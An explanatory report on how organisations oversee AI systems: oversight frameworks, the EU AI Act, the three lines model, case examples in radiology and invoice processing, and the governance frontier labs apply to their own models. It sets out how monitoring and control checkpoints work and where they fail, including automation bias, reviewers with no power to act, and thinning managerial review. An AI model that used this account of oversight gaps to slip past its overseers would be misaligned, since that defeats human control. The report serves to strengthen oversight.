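# How Organisations Oversee AI in Everyday Work, from Front-Line Review to the Board

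## What human oversight of AI means inside an organisation

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who have the power to intervene, to reduce harm from its use. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and universities use them to answer students' questions. These systems will sometimes be wrong, so the organisation gives certain people, called overseers, the job of watching the system, correcting its output and stopping it if necessary. Overseers work at very different levels of an organisation. One may check a single output before it reaches a patient, while another sees only a monthly chart of error rates.

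Oversight is one kind of what auditors call a control, a procedure or technical limit that an organisation puts in place to prevent, detect or correct errors. Some controls, such as a spending cap built into purchasing software, work even when nobody is paying attention, but oversight works only if a person notices a problem and acts on it.

### The work and the watching of the work

Laws and policies often call for human oversight without specifying what it should consist of. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill that gap with a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene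 when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it.

The most important word in this definition is "deliberate", which means that somebody has to assign the oversight, train the people who do it and give them a place in the organisation. If a nurse happens to spot a strange AI recommendation, that helps the hospital, but the hospital cannot count it as its oversight. "Sufficiently" matters as well, because overseers may still miss some problems under this definition. Gaube and colleagues judge whether oversight is effective by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing an overseer is not enough by itself.

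Effective oversight can be more or less ambitious. The least ambitious form is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer has to find bad outputs while the system keeps running and decide whether to override them. The most demanding form is synergy, where people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is hard partly because overseers can also do damage by overriding correct outputs.

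The framework then separates two layers of activity. The task layer consists of the job, the AI system, the people who use it (if there are any) and the rules around them. The oversight layer consists of the job of overseeing, with its own staff, tools and rules. The framework's running example is a radiology department with an AI tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and makes the medical decision. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the change in a model's performance over time. The separation matters for staff rotas, because the tool may save time in the task layer but checking it takes time in the oversight layer. A department that plans only for the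 saving leaves the checking to staff who happen to have time.

### Three kinds of oversight in one radiology department

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into three types. Real-time oversight means checking individual outputs as they occur and halting or overriding bad ones before they do harm. Systemic oversight means watching for patterns across many outputs and then changing the model, the task, the staff's training or the organisation's procedures. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties.

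Suppose the tool misses a small bleed on one patient's scan. The reporting radiologist sees it on the image, disregards the tool and writes the correct report. This is real-time oversight, and it is enough for this patient. The radiologist also files a discrepancy report. This is an escalation, which means passing a case or a warning to someone with more authority or expertise. A month later, the clinical safety team notices that the misses cluster on scans from one new machine, a pattern no single case could have shown, and the department restricts the tool. A compliance officer then has to establish whether the hospital was using the tool outside its approved purpose, and may insist on retraining. The table shows who does what in the paper's fuller version of the example.

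| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Reporting radiologists | Senior radiologists, heads of imaging types, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | The tool's flags and confidence scores, set against the image and the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after software updates | Audit findings, adverse event notices, signs of use outside the approval |
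| When | Continuously, scan by scan | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate | Retrain or recalibrate, narrow the permitted uses, change protocols, suspend the tool | Require retraining, restrict or withdraw approval, impose reporting duties |

The compliance column is the most loosely defined of the three. Under the framework's general definition, compliance overseers monitor in real time, but in the radiology example they work from scheduled audits and incident notices. The example also groups outside regulators with the hospital's own officers. Many organisations also divide risk duties by the three lines model, which separates those who run an activity, those who challenge how its risks are managed, and internal audit.

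Every kind of oversight follows the same cycle: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor again to see the effect. The radiologist completes one cycle while reading a scan. At the systemic level, different people share the steps. In the paper's example, the clinical safety officer monitors the dashboards and assesses the clinical effect of the errors, a radiology governance committee decides to limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor. A warning can stall at any of these handovers.

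People can disagree about how much weight each kind of oversight deserves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That is right for the missed bleed, but less convincing for another case that Gaube and colleagues work through, in which an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores. A hiring manager who is warned about audio quality can set aside one applicant's score and judge the interview independently. But only the technician with the aggregate figures can see whether a whole group of applicants is scoring lower, and the compliance officer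 has to judge whether the difference is a fairness problem.

The framework is a vocabulary and a planning aid, and nobody has yet shown that departments which adopt it have fewer accidents. Its authors, working in sub-teams, tried the accompanying template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology to see whether they could fill it in and whether it was useful. The exercise revealed at least one real design flaw. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

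### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues set out five preconditions for human oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervening. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act.

The cues must first be available. If the hospital's logs record the tool's outputs but not the radiologists' corrections, even a diligent safety officer won't find the cluster of misses. The overseer must then notice the cues. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver responsible for overseeing it was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep the driver's attention.

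An overseer can notice a cue and still misread it. A radiologist may see a faint shadow but dismiss it because the tool has not flagged it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Experiments have found it in experienced professionals as well as novices. An overseer with this bias can let an error through even with every relevant fact on the screen.

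Under the framework, overseers must be able to intervene, which requires formal authority, the skill to carry out the intervention, an accurate grasp of the situation, coordination with other overseers, and willingness. Following earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS treats willingness as a separate condition, called "fitting intentions", because an overseer who could stop a harmful decision may have been given reasons not to.

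Finally, overseers need an intervention that works in the circumstances, as well as the authority to intervene. Air traffic controllers may disable a malfunctioning AI tool, but they cannot pause the aircraft already in the air. Many air traffic organisations therefore keep basic backup systems with just enough function to land everyone safely. Without a backup, permission to switch off the main system would be of little use.

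A failure at any one of these points is enough to make human oversight ineffective, and several tend to occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers formally oversaw the algorithm and had the authority to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the outputs were presented in a form that made them hard to judge. The EDPS also says that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

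### Use, testing and audit

Overseeing an AI system is different from using it, but Gaube and colleagues describe these as roles, and the same person may hold both. A radiologist who consults a tool to reach a diagnosis is a user. The same radiologist acts as an overseer when they judge that the tool's output is wrong, override it and report the pattern of error.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue that approving every output is not enough to make someone an overseer. They adopt a distinction by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux between a human in the loop, without whose contribution the process yields no output, and a human on the loop, who stands outside the normal process and can correct its output. On their account, only the human on the loop provides oversight, and someone who gives a required approval as a matter of routine does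 not. This is hard to reconcile with the radiology example, where the radiologist who signs the report is also the real-time overseer. Baum and Laux also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, so the field has apparently not settled the point.

The two views are easier to reconcile if the step and the activity have separate names. The step is a checkpoint, a point in a workflow where a person must review, approve or reject an output. The activity is oversight, which requires the person to check the output against their own evidence and be able to refuse it. A manager can confirm from the workflow software that a checkpoint exists, but finding out whether oversight happens there takes more effort.

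The study by Faas and colleagues also followed eight tutors on a university statistics course over a three-month lecture period. The tutors reviewed anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. On top of their teaching and grading, they had to comment on the assistant's behaviour in at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of these comments before they affected what students saw, so the team used them to update the model only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. By the definition above, they did plenty of monitoring but had very little power to intervene. The researchers conclude that the missing link between the tutors' comments and the assistant's behaviour was a defect in the oversight itself, which better screen design could not fix. Eight tutors on one course cannot show how common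 this is, but an organisation could easily copy the arrangement without noticing that its reviewers have little power to change anything.

Testing before release is a separate safeguard that can remove faults no overseer should have to catch. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was released in the expectation that doctors would spot its mistakes. Some of its recommendations were unsafe, and many doctors lacked both the time and the understanding of the system to challenge them confidently. The EDPS uses this case to argue that oversight should complement thorough testing, never replace it.

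Audit is harder to distinguish from oversight, because overseers also review past records. A senior radiologist who reviews last month's diagnoses and can have the tool restricted as a result is carrying out systemic oversight, even if the review comes late. An audit in the stricter sense examines the oversight itself, including whether the radiologists really check the diagnoses and whether they catch any errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect such examinations to range from simple checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and warned about overtrust, and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could meet all of these criteria while its overseers missed every error, which is the reason to test their performance directly.

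### Oversight as a legal duty

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), the legal scholar Goldenfein objects to treating human oversight as a single thing. He argues that the law sometimes requires a human as a final decision-maker, sometimes as a system operator and sometimes as an input to a supply chain, and that each arrangement distributes power and liability differently. A framework that has to be filled in afresh for every use partly answers this objection. But Goldenfein also insists that organisations use overseers to manage efficiency and to settle who takes the blame, and a definition whose only goal is to reduce harm leaves this out.

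The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to oversee systems it classes as high-risk between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation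 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties without changing the wording of either. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The interview-scoring system would come under the earlier date, and a head-scan tool sold as a medical device would normally come under the later one. Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

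## How oversight duties are divided between management layers

The AI Act leaves each organisation to choose its own overseers, and most have several at different ranks. The table shows how a fictional manufacturer with a few thousand suppliers might divide oversight of an AI agent that handles their invoices. An AI agent is a system that carries out several steps and takes actions with little human direction. This one reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a payment. Most finance departments have people in jobs like those in the table.

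| | What they see | What they can change | How fast they can act | What they report upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk (front-line reviewer) | One draft payment, with its invoice and purchase order | That payment | Minutes, before the money leaves | Rejected drafts, suspected fraud |
| Accounts supervisor (line manager) | The team's queue and its corrections | Who reviews what, how many drafts each clerk gets, whether to hold a batch | The same day | Backlogs, errors that keep coming back |
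| Head of finance operations (middle manager) | Error and correction figures from every site | The workflow, and the limits below which payments go out without review | Days or weeks | Monthly trends, incidents, requests for staff |
| Chief financial officer (executive) | Summaries, large losses, audit findings | Budgets, staffing, the choice of system | Weeks, or hours in an emergency | Losses compared with the agreed limit, serious incidents |
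| Board | Quarterly papers, internal audit's reports | How much risk the company accepts, and who runs it | The next meeting, or a special one | Accounts to shareholders and regulators |

The clerk sees the agent's work most closely and can step in fastest, but can fix only one payment at a time. If a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agent starts to misread the totals, clerks at three sites may each correct a draft and move on. Only the head of finance operations, who sees corrections from all the sites, can tell that they share one cause, and only if the clerks recorded why they changed the amounts. The board may learn of the fault months later, as part of an aggregate figure, or never. People higher up can change more, but they learn of problems later, from summaries by people who are partly reporting on their own work.

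Rank also affects what people are willing to say. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) used existing research on hospitals in England and Wales to examine how AI might affect clinical oversight. It points out that teams, more than individuals, oversee medical decisions. Senior doctors oversee juniors partly by questioning their reasoning, but the difference in rank can stop juniors from sharing opinions and even relevant facts. The hospitals also struggled to keep digital specialists, partly because the pay system graded them as administrative or clerical staff, and few specialists held senior posts. As a result, the people best placed to explain an AI system's weaknesses were often missing from the meetings where senior staff made decisions about it.

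### Who does the task, who answers for it and who can change it

Responsibility means doing a task, accountability means answering for the result, and authority means being able to change the outcome. In the payments example, the clerks are responsible for checking drafts, and the head of finance operations is accountable if the company pays the wrong supplier. Each clerk has authority over individual drafts. But if only the IT department can change the software's limits, the head of finance operations has to answer for payments she cannot prevent without IT's help.

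Many organisations seem to hold their technology function accountable for AI-supported decisions. PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), based on research by CIO.com, found that 63% did so. PwC objects that the consequences often fall on another part of the business, and that people who run a technology are poor judges of whether its results are right. It also reports that 93% of decision-makers considered AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% had embedded it consistently across the organisation. PwC gives no sample size and sells advice on the problems it describes, so the 63% is a rough indication at best.

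ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* describes two other surveys. In 2025, Asana, a maker of work-management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain and found that a third did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. The *Wharton 2025 AI Adoption Report* found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer, but ITPro does not give that survey's sample.

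The Wharton and Asana figures measure different things, although ITPro treats the first as support for the second. A company can have a clear owner for every process that uses AI without having a chief AI officer, and even where there is one, clerks may not know who that person is. The Asana result is more worrying for oversight, because employees who notice a fault can't escalate it if they don't know where to report it.

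### Formal and real authority

In the PwC research, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. Without that understanding, the right to override may give little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

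In their model, a boss has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. The boss investigates and has probability E of learning which project is best for her. The subordinate has probability e of learning which is best for him. If the boss learns which project is best for her, she chooses it. Otherwise she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, even though the boss could have overruled him every time.

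It rarely makes sense for her to investigate everything. Let B be what she gains from her best project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the project he prefers. She investigates up to the point where the benefit of a little more looking equals its cost:

(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of investigating

The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or his interests come closer to hers, so she checks a good subordinate less. This is a sensible use of her time, but it makes her less likely to catch his occasional bad proposal.

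The number of subordinates matters too, because they share the boss's attention. Suppose α is 0.8, e is 0.9, and each additional unit of investigation gets harder in proportion to the boss's total effort. Suppose also that with one subordinate, she learns enough to decide for herself 56% of the time. With five, she makes the same total effort but learns enough to decide for herself only about 11% of the time for each subordinate. Each subordinate's real authority rises from roughly 40% of decisions to 80%, although the company's rules on who decides haven't changed. These illustrative numbers hold the subordinates' effort fixed. In the full model, subordinates who expect less interference work harder on their proposals, which gives the boss even less reason to investigate.

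Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who can start investigating a proposal only once it arrives. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the sooner she stops investigating, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it without investigating at all. A clerk who must clear two hundred drafts before the bank's afternoon deadline is in much the same position.

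The boss can also let the subordinate act first and reverse the decision later if necessary. Since reversal is costly, the boss will use it only for large mistakes. A company that lets the agent send small payments without approval should expect to leave many small errors uncorrected, because recovering the money would cost more than the errors do.

One part of Aghion and Tirole's argument applies to people but not to AI. They see some benefit in a boss's loss of control, because subordinates who expect her to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. In their model, a company does best to keep its managers somewhat overloaded, which makes a promise not to interfere credible. Rejecting an invoice agent's drafts does not discourage it, so the company gains no extra effort by checking it loosely. But the clerks who check the drafts may well become discouraged if their supervisor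 keeps overruling them. They may also tell the supervisor less, because in the model a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's does better by withholding information, since an informed boss is more likely to overrule him.

### The three lines model

One remedy for overloaded managers is to have other people check how they handle risk, usually under the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and information security, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' earlier statement, the *Three Lines Model*, the board answers to stakeholders for its oversight of the organisation.

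These lines are different from ranks. In the payments example, everyone from the clerk to the chief financial officer belongs to the first line, because they all run the payment process or manage the people who do.

The model grew out of practice in finance. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised the model internationally in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, since companies also have to take risks to succeed. In July 2026 it replaced its guidance again with *Statements of Position* (2026), which now address the board as the main audience and put more emphasis on coordination between the lines. Protecht and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, both observe that the core structure has not changed.

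Under the three lines model, the first line at a company that develops AI would run from research leads and product managers up to the executive in charge of research or products. Risk, legal and compliance teams would form the second line, helping and challenging the first, and internal audit would be the third, reporting to the board. The main argument for this arrangement is that it would expose risks that two teams had each left to the other. It would also give board members, who mostly work part-time, a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Both arguments are plausible, but there seems to be no good study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, at AI companies or elsewhere. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better.

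### Who approves, limits, challenges and audits a payment

*Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (Serine, 2026), by the co-founder of the vendor KLA Digital, sets out what each line should do once an AI system acts inside a business process. Serine starts with the business team, which she says must be able to explain in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide.

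The manufacturer's head of finance operations sets these limits, within the risk the board has agreed to accept. The agent may pay a known supplier up to £500 if the invoice matches the purchase order. A clerk approves anything larger, and the supervisor must also approve payments above £10,000. If an invoice has new bank details, the software blocks the payment until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

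The risk team challenges the limits by asking why the figure is £500, how many automatic payments were wrong, and who will reconsider the limits when the vendor updates the model. It also decides what evidence the clerks must keep, how many automatic payments somebody should check afterwards, and which problems go to the chief financial officer or the board. It doesn't approve payments itself, because it would then be challenging its own decisions.

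Internal audit picks a sample of payments and traces each one from the invoice to the bank. Serine wants auditors to check that an approval exists, and also whether the reviewer had enough information to disagree with the system and whether escalation worked under time pressure.

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with new bank details. The agent drafts the payment and the software blocks it. A busy clerk ticks the box confirming the telephone call without making it, and the payment goes through. A week later the risk team compares the ticked boxes with the telephone records and finds that a dozen of the confirmed calls were never made. If the risk team misses them, internal audit may find them at the end of the quarter. Neither team is likely to recover this payment, but both can stop clerks from skipping the call in future.

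### Is the model too slow for agents?

An AI agent can make thousands of payments between two meetings of a risk committee. PwC's *The end of traditional internal audit* warns that audits built on point-in-time testing and backward-looking reviews can provide assurance too late. PwC's research on oversight found that many organisations review their controls on human involvement quarterly or less often. Serine adds that a vendor may update the model between reviews, so controls that passed their tests in January may no longer fit the system in April.

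The usual reply is that companies can keep the three lines but apply them differently. In a white paper for financial firms, IBM argues that agents require more explicit and continuous use of existing risk frameworks rather than a new one for AI. The block on new bank details supports this view. The head of finance operations decided on it in advance and the software applies it to every payment, so it works in time even if the risk committee is slow to act.

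A limit like this only works against problems that somebody has foreseen. To catch the rest, the company needs to watch the agent while it operates, and KPMG's *The agentic opportunity* (2026) recommends real-time monitoring over retrospective audit. KPMG also wants internal audit to take part from the design phase, but auditors who helped to design a limit would later have to judge their own work. The IIA calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties. Protecht considers these sensible but doubts that they resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work. The objection is therefore a strong argument against auditing only once a year, but a much weaker one against the division of duties itself. IBM, KPMG and PwC all sell help with making such changes.

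### Do more layers mean that nobody is responsible?

A common complaint about the three lines is that putting several people in charge leaves no one responsible. In the hiring case from Gaube and colleagues, for example, two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, but the complaint also has an economic version.

Aghion and Tirole imagine several partners who share a project's profit equally. If one of them investigates, all of them benefit but that partner does all the work, so each has less reason to investigate than a sole owner would. Whether the group finds out less depends on how the burden of investigating grows with effort. If it grows as the square of the effort, adding partners reduces the chance that any of them finds out. But if a quick look is very easy and a deeper one is prohibitively hard, every partner will take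 the quick look, and adding partners raises that chance. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a problem this way, three partners looking independently have a 66% chance between them.

Independence matters because three managers who approve the same payment from the same screen are likely to miss the same things, and each can assume that the other two have looked properly. The manufacturer's reviewers look at different evidence: the clerk sees an invoice, the risk team sees a pattern across many payments, and the auditors see the records of the checks themselves. A different kind of check may be worth adding even where a third signature would probably be a waste of time.

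Companies can also name one accountable person without relieving everyone else of responsibility. Morgan and colleagues describe this arrangement in hospitals in England and Wales, where each admitted patient has a named consultant who is responsible for their care, but the other professionals in the team remain liable for their own part in a joint decision. That liability gives them a reason to speak up, although the reluctance of junior doctors shows that it doesn't guarantee they will.

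### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Even when every decision has a clear owner, the rules may have little effect on what people do. Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and technology at the University of Bochum, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes this practice as resting less on formal rules than on conventions, which develop gradually as people find that they help coordinate the work. A manager can order clerks to question the agent's drafts, but whether they do so also depends on what their colleagues do and how the last person who delayed a payment run was treated.

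*Keeping the organization in the loop* (Herrmann, 2025) presents an idea that Herrmann developed with Sabine Pfeiffer as a complement to the advice to keep a human in the loop. A person can oversee an AI system only if the organisation gives them time, training and explicit permission to reject its output, and only if other people act on what they find.

The idea came from research on predictive maintenance, in which software warns that a machine is likely to fail. At one car factory, the plant operator received the warning and inspected the machine. The operator could disregard a false warning, but the system would keep making the same mistake until someone adjusted it. To do that, the operator needed help from the master craftsman, specialist workshops and an employee with special responsibility for the system. A real fault could involve even more people, such as the works council if the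 repair meant weekend work. Sometimes the only way to find out whether a warning was right was to ignore it and see what happened. That could stop production, so someone with enough authority had to accept the risk beforehand.

Herrmann and Pfeiffer concluded that oversight involves four connected loops of work. People use the AI system's output, adjust the system, do the original job it supports, and respond to outside changes such as a new supplier of parts. "Human in the loop" usually refers only to the first. At the manufacturer, a clerk who corrects a misread invoice is using the output, and someone else has to adjust the agent so it reads the next one correctly.

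Managers have to connect these loops, and Herrmann gives them some specific duties. They should decide who may intervene and under what conditions, and make sure other affected teams know when an intervention is in force. They should also check the oversight itself, including whether past interventions were reasonable and whether the people with a veto have the skill to use it. If staff keep making the same correction, managers should consider changing the system. When a clerk has diligently corrected the same supplier's invoices forty times, the clerk's managers have neglected this duty.

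This evidence comes from interviews at two car factories in 2016 and 2017, long before companies had AI agents like today's. The interviews show how many people a single warning can involve, but they cannot show that companies which organise this well have fewer failures. Herrmann does not claim to have found the best arrangement. He thinks the extra effort is more worthwhile the more a company is trying to improve and innovate.

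### Fewer managers with more people to manage

Much of this coordination falls to middle managers, and some companies now hope that AI will let them manage with fewer layers. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* argues for removing layers, which it says exist because people used to be the most reliable way to gather, interpret and pass on information. It argues that AI can now do much of this, so companies can combine roles and have each manager supervise more people.

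Deloitte illustrates the change with the monthly closing of the accounts at a medium-sized technology company. Before the change, an accountant reconciles the figures, an analyst explains them, and a manager rewrites the draft and assembles the presentation. The work changes hands five times and takes six to eight working days. Afterwards, software matches the figures, the accountant and analyst have the same type of role and write the report with an AI assistant, and the manager reviews it once. The work takes three or four days, and the manager's writing time falls from about two days to less than half a day. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody in the example loses their job.

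The important change for oversight is that the manager no longer spends two days rewriting the report. A manager who rewrites a report has to read it closely and may notice that a number makes no sense. Deloitte's answer is to replace that lost check with explicit checkpoints, where a large enough variance triggers a mandatory review and the system records the evidence. This is probably better at catching errors that show up as large variances, but it may be worse at catching a plausible but false explanation, which a manager who knows the business might have questioned while rewriting.

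There is also a risk that the company counts the saved time twice. In the earlier calculation, a boss with five subordinates was informed about 11% of each one's decisions. If she takes over another five from a manager who has left, the figure falls to about 6%. The day and a half she saves each month could make up for this if she spends it on review. But if the company has already used that saving to justify giving her more subordinates, she has no extra time for checking.

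Deloitte accepts that flattening does not suit every process and works best where errors are easy to see and reverse. Where the law or good practice requires a separation of duties, as with some financial controls and safety-critical decisions, Deloitte recommends combining the preparation but keeping the approval separate. For example, the manufacturer could let one person handle an invoice from arrival to draft payment, as long as someone else releases the money. Deloitte also warns that companies which remove managers without replacing what they did tend to get "shadow approvals", where staff who are unsure about a decision ask a trusted colleague who has no formal authority and leaves no record for auditors.

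Deloitte offers little evidence on how removing management layers affects review. Its 2026 survey found that a third of organisations were using AI to deeply transform core processes or business models, and that another third were redesigning key processes around it, but neither figure measures management layers. Deloitte also cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who found that AI assistance made customer service staff 15% more productive on average and the least experienced 34% more productive. This supports the claim that software can pass on some of the advice that senior colleagues used to give, but it does not show whether a team with fewer managers misses more errors.

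A company can look for the answer in its own records. Deloitte suggests tracking rework, reversed decisions, incidents and audit findings, along with managers' workload and staff burnout. If the manufacturer abolishes the post of head of finance operations, it should also decide who will compare corrections across the sites. Otherwise, the clerks would still fix misread invoices one at a time and the chief financial officer would still receive a summary, but neither would see that one supplier's new layout was causing all the errors.

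## How AI developers organise oversight of their own models and agents

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They also have to monitor the copies their own staff use, sometimes for months before the public can use the model. The harms they plan for can be very large. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

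Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish rules on who is responsible for what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework, and its current version took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

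| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, which can reject the group's advice |
| Who else can stop a model | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only for one kind of argument | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
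| What reaches the board | Each approved Risk Report with the internal criticism of it, and quarterly news of alleged breaches | Release decisions, and material changes to the governance framework |
| How staff raise concerns | Comments on the Risk Report, and named or anonymous reports of breaches | Escalation of possible safety incidents |

### Who decides whether a model is safe enough

Anthropic's Risk Report covers the models it has released and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. After experts draft it, colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.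 The directors therefore normally learn of a decision after management has made it. But they also receive the internal criticism, so they depend less on a summary by the people whose work they are judging.

Anthropic might want to justify a risky model on the grounds that competitors' models already pose much the same danger, so its own adds little. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This check seems sensible, because the argument gets stronger as other companies get more careless.

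The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports that somebody has broken it. A company following the three lines model would probably give some of these jobs to other people.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group does not make the decision itself. The Safety and Security Committee oversees what management does with the advice. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, the committee can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had delayed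 some releases. His testimony is better evidence of oversight than anything in the frameworks, because it shows directors using their formal power.

The companies also differ in how much they commit to in advance. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. It has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

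Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer promises to do alone. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

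*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces and discusses an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, the new rule relies more on the judgement of the people making the decision. They previously had to establish whether particular safeguards were ready, but now they have to judge whether an argument for safety is strong enough. They could much more easily convince themselves that a weak argument is sufficient than that a missing safeguard is in place.

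Published roles can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 names the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The new groups may do the work just as well, but an employee with a warning now has to know which one to tell.

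### How staff can object

Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy promised the full version to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is now too sensitive to share that widely as the company grows. The change matters because the policy relies partly on employees who read the report to object if the public version leaves out something important.

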